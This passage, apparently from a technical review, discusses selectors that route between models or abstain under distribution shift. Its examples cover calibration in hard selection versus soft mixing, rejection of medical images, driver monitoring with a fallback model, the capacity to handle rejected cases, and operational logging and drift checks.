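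A selector can also meet a limit on violations by almost never using the simple model. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that must keep errors below a maximum and also answer a minimum share of questions after the data shift. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method could certify both requirements in 583 when it was given the exact shift, but in only 8 when it had to estimate it. None of the certificates was wrong. The method declined to certify a system that was calibrated on one collection of reading questions and then moved to another based on news articles.

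### Calibrated members in hard selection and soft mixing

Distribution shift can also make a system's stated confidence unreliable. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) compared hard selection with weighted (soft) mixing.

Under hard selection, the whole system is calibrated if each member is calibrated on the cases the selector sends to it. Suppose two members each answer with 80% confidence and are right on 80% of the cases they receive. The system's answers at that confidence are then right 80% of the time, even if a shift changes the share of cases sent to each member.

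The system stays calibrated only while each member's accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same. If fog makes a member right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, the system is no longer calibrated. Calibrating a member on all cases isn't enough, because the selector may send it mainly the cases on which it is overconfident. A calibrated system can also choose the wrong member. For example, it may accurately report 60% confidence after sending a case to a member with a 60% chance of being right, when another member had a 90% chance.

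A soft mixture can lose calibration when the mix of cases changes, even if its members behave as before. Suppose the mixture predicts a 70% chance of an event for two kinds of case, using different weights and member predictions for each. The event happens in 80% of one kind and 60% of the other. If both are equally common, 70% is right on average. If the riskier kind becomes nine times as common as the other, the event happens 78% of the time, but the mixture still predicts 70%. Wong and colleagues prove that a mixture stays calibrated under every such change only if its prediction matches the event's frequency for each combination of weights and member predictions, which calibrating each member does not ensure.

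The experiments tested soft mixtures of four members on image and text tasks. The table shows the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on two difficult subsets.

| Method | Images that people label inconsistently | Comments that mention demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.276 | 0.105 |
| Soft mixture | 0.281 | 0.108 |
| Soft mixture with calibrated members | 0.262 | 0.101 |
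| Soft mixture trained with more weight on large errors | 0.074 | 0.037 |

Calibrating the members helped only slightly, as the theory suggests. However, the single model was almost as badly calibrated as the mixture, so mixing was probably not the main cause of the error. The new training method also reduced accuracy on the difficult images from 63.7% to 61.2% and raised the calibration error on the full image set from 0.055 to 0.090. These experiments used soft mixing, so the evidence about hard selection comes only from the proof.

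### Rejecting medical images

When every predictor is wrong, the system can still abstain. *RACER* (2026), which describes a language-model router, treats abstention as choosing an extra "null model" that is the right choice whenever all the real models fail. Because a system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, *Safe to Stop?* (2026), on AI agents that diagnose patients, requires evidence that an agent makes few errors and also that it completes enough diagnoses by itself.

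*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the risk that a group of three or five image classifiers is wrong. The network receives two numbers: the highest probability in the classifiers' averaged prediction, which measures confidence, and the entropy of that prediction, which measures how evenly it is spread over the possible diagnoses. The paper calls the entropy "disagreement". If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the system rejects the image and passes it to a clinician.

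They tested it on twelve sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible share of images accepted. On average, it was 68.2% lower than with an ordinary confidence threshold.

The improvement can be much smaller at the one threshold a hospital would use. On 324 brain scans from one set, an ordinary threshold on five classifiers rejected 15 scans and left 16 errors among the rest. DEGRE rejected 24 scans and left about 14 errors, although the main measure had fallen by about 80%. Its accuracy on accepted scans was 95.4%, below the 99% target.

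It is also unclear how much disagreement contributed, because entropy is a poor measure of it. Three classifiers that each give a diagnosis a probability of 90% have the same average, and therefore the same entropy, as three that give it 100%, 100% and 70%. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the entropy depends entirely on the confidence, so it adds no information. A better measure would compare the classifiers' separate predictions.

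### Missed danger in driver monitoring

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector for a system that monitors the driver of a partly automated car. A fast model uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to judge whether the demand on the driver is low or high. The selector can accept the fast model's answer, abstain and trigger a cautious intervention, or consult a slower vision-language model. The researchers penalized accepting "low" when demand is high more heavily than other errors, and set a separate penalty for abstaining.

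The selector accepted an answer in about 84% of cases. The table compares it with other ways of abstaining equally often.

| Method | High-demand cases accepted as low |
|---|---|
| Always accept the fast model | 17.4% |
| Abstain at random | 14.7% |
| Abstain when confidence is low | 10.3% |
| Learned selector | 5.3% |

Thresholds on entropy and on the margin between the two answers also gave exactly 10.3%, as expected, because all three measures rank the cases identically when there are only two possible answers.

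The selector did not help the system recognise more high-demand cases. It abstained on 12.7% of them and missed or abstained on 18.0% in total, slightly more than the 17.4% that the fast model missed. The benefit therefore depends on what the intervention does when the selector abstains.

Making the fast model predict "high" more readily might have achieved much of the same reduction in misses without any abstention. The model missed 658 of 3,788 high-demand cases but raised only 3 false alarms in 466 low-demand ones. A monitor that always predicted "high" would have missed none and been right on about 89% of the test cases. The matched comparison doesn't include a fast model adjusted in this way.

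The results may not carry over to other drivers or situations. Thresholds that met a risk target on one group of drivers and scenarios drifted from that target on others. A predictor given only the driver's scenario had an average accuracy across the two classes of 90.9%, against 91.0% for the fast model.

### Who handles the rejected cases

An abstention is safe only if someone or something can deal with the case in time. DEGRE passes its rejected images to clinicians, but the researchers did not measure how accurately clinicians read them or how long patients waited. If a department handled 1,000 scans a day and DEGRE rejected 7.4% of them, as it did on the brain scans, clinicians would have 74 extra scans to read. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 12 hours, and an urgent haemorrhage could be anywhere in the queue.

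A car allows much less time. The slow model in the driver-monitoring study takes 8.6 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 172 m. The slow model was also less reliable than the fast one, missing 21.0% of high-demand cases. In three of four training runs, the selector learned never to use it, so the usual response was an immediate intervention. The study did not test whether the intervention made drivers safer. The selector abstained in about one case in six, so drivers might also start to ignore the warnings.

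When designers choose the rejection threshold, they need to consider how many rejected cases the people or fallback system can handle. They also need a rule for what happens when nobody handles a case in time. For example, a car could slow down, or a scan could move to the front of the queue.

### What to log in operation

Operators need records that let them detect when a selector's error bound no longer holds. For every case, they should record the selector's score, its threshold, the chosen predictor and the version of each model, since updating any model can invalidate the bound. When the selector abstains, they should also record who or what took over, how long the handover took and what happened.

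Selection rates are the easiest signal to monitor. A sudden change in how often the selector uses a member can reveal an outage, a collapse onto one member or a change in the incoming cases. Operators should also break the rates down by conditions such as night and rain, because opposite changes under different conditions can cancel out in the overall rates.

Selection rates don't measure whether a selector chose well, but an operator can check by running all the members on a random sample of cases and later comparing their errors. The selector's regret on a case is the chosen member's error minus the lowest error of any member. If the chosen member is off by 3 m and the others by 2 m and 7 m, the regret is 1 m. Regret is never negative, so operators should also record how the chosen member's error differs from the default member's. If the default was the one off by 7 m, the selector reduced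 the error by 4 m.

The sample has to be random, because operators who check only cases where the members disagree will never find the mistakes that all the members share. They may need to sample separately from the cases sent to each member, because 1,000 random cases would include only about 20 from a member that the selector uses 2% of the time. For planners, the other members' results have to come from simulation or replay.

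Disagreement among members and drift can prompt a closer look before the true outcomes are known. The log should keep each member's prediction so that operators can measure disagreement. Drift measures compare recent inputs and confidence with those from the period when the designer set the threshold. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, note that drift detectors can miss harmful changes and raise alarms over harmless ones. Their system uses drift signals to estimate the kind of change under way, which helps it choose a response and decide how many recent cases to check. It draws those cases at random, obtains the correct answers and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate that stays valid however often the system checks it. If the limit is too high, the system abstains or hands over control, and can then return to an earlier model or retrain.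 They report almost no safety violations in tests on three changing data streams.

Small samples can confirm only loose limits on the error rate. If 100 checked cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 3% for a single check, and a limit that allows for repeated checks is higher. Correct answers may also arrive late. If they take a week, the limit describes last week's cases, and until new answers arrive the operator can rely only on selection rates, disagreement and drift signals.
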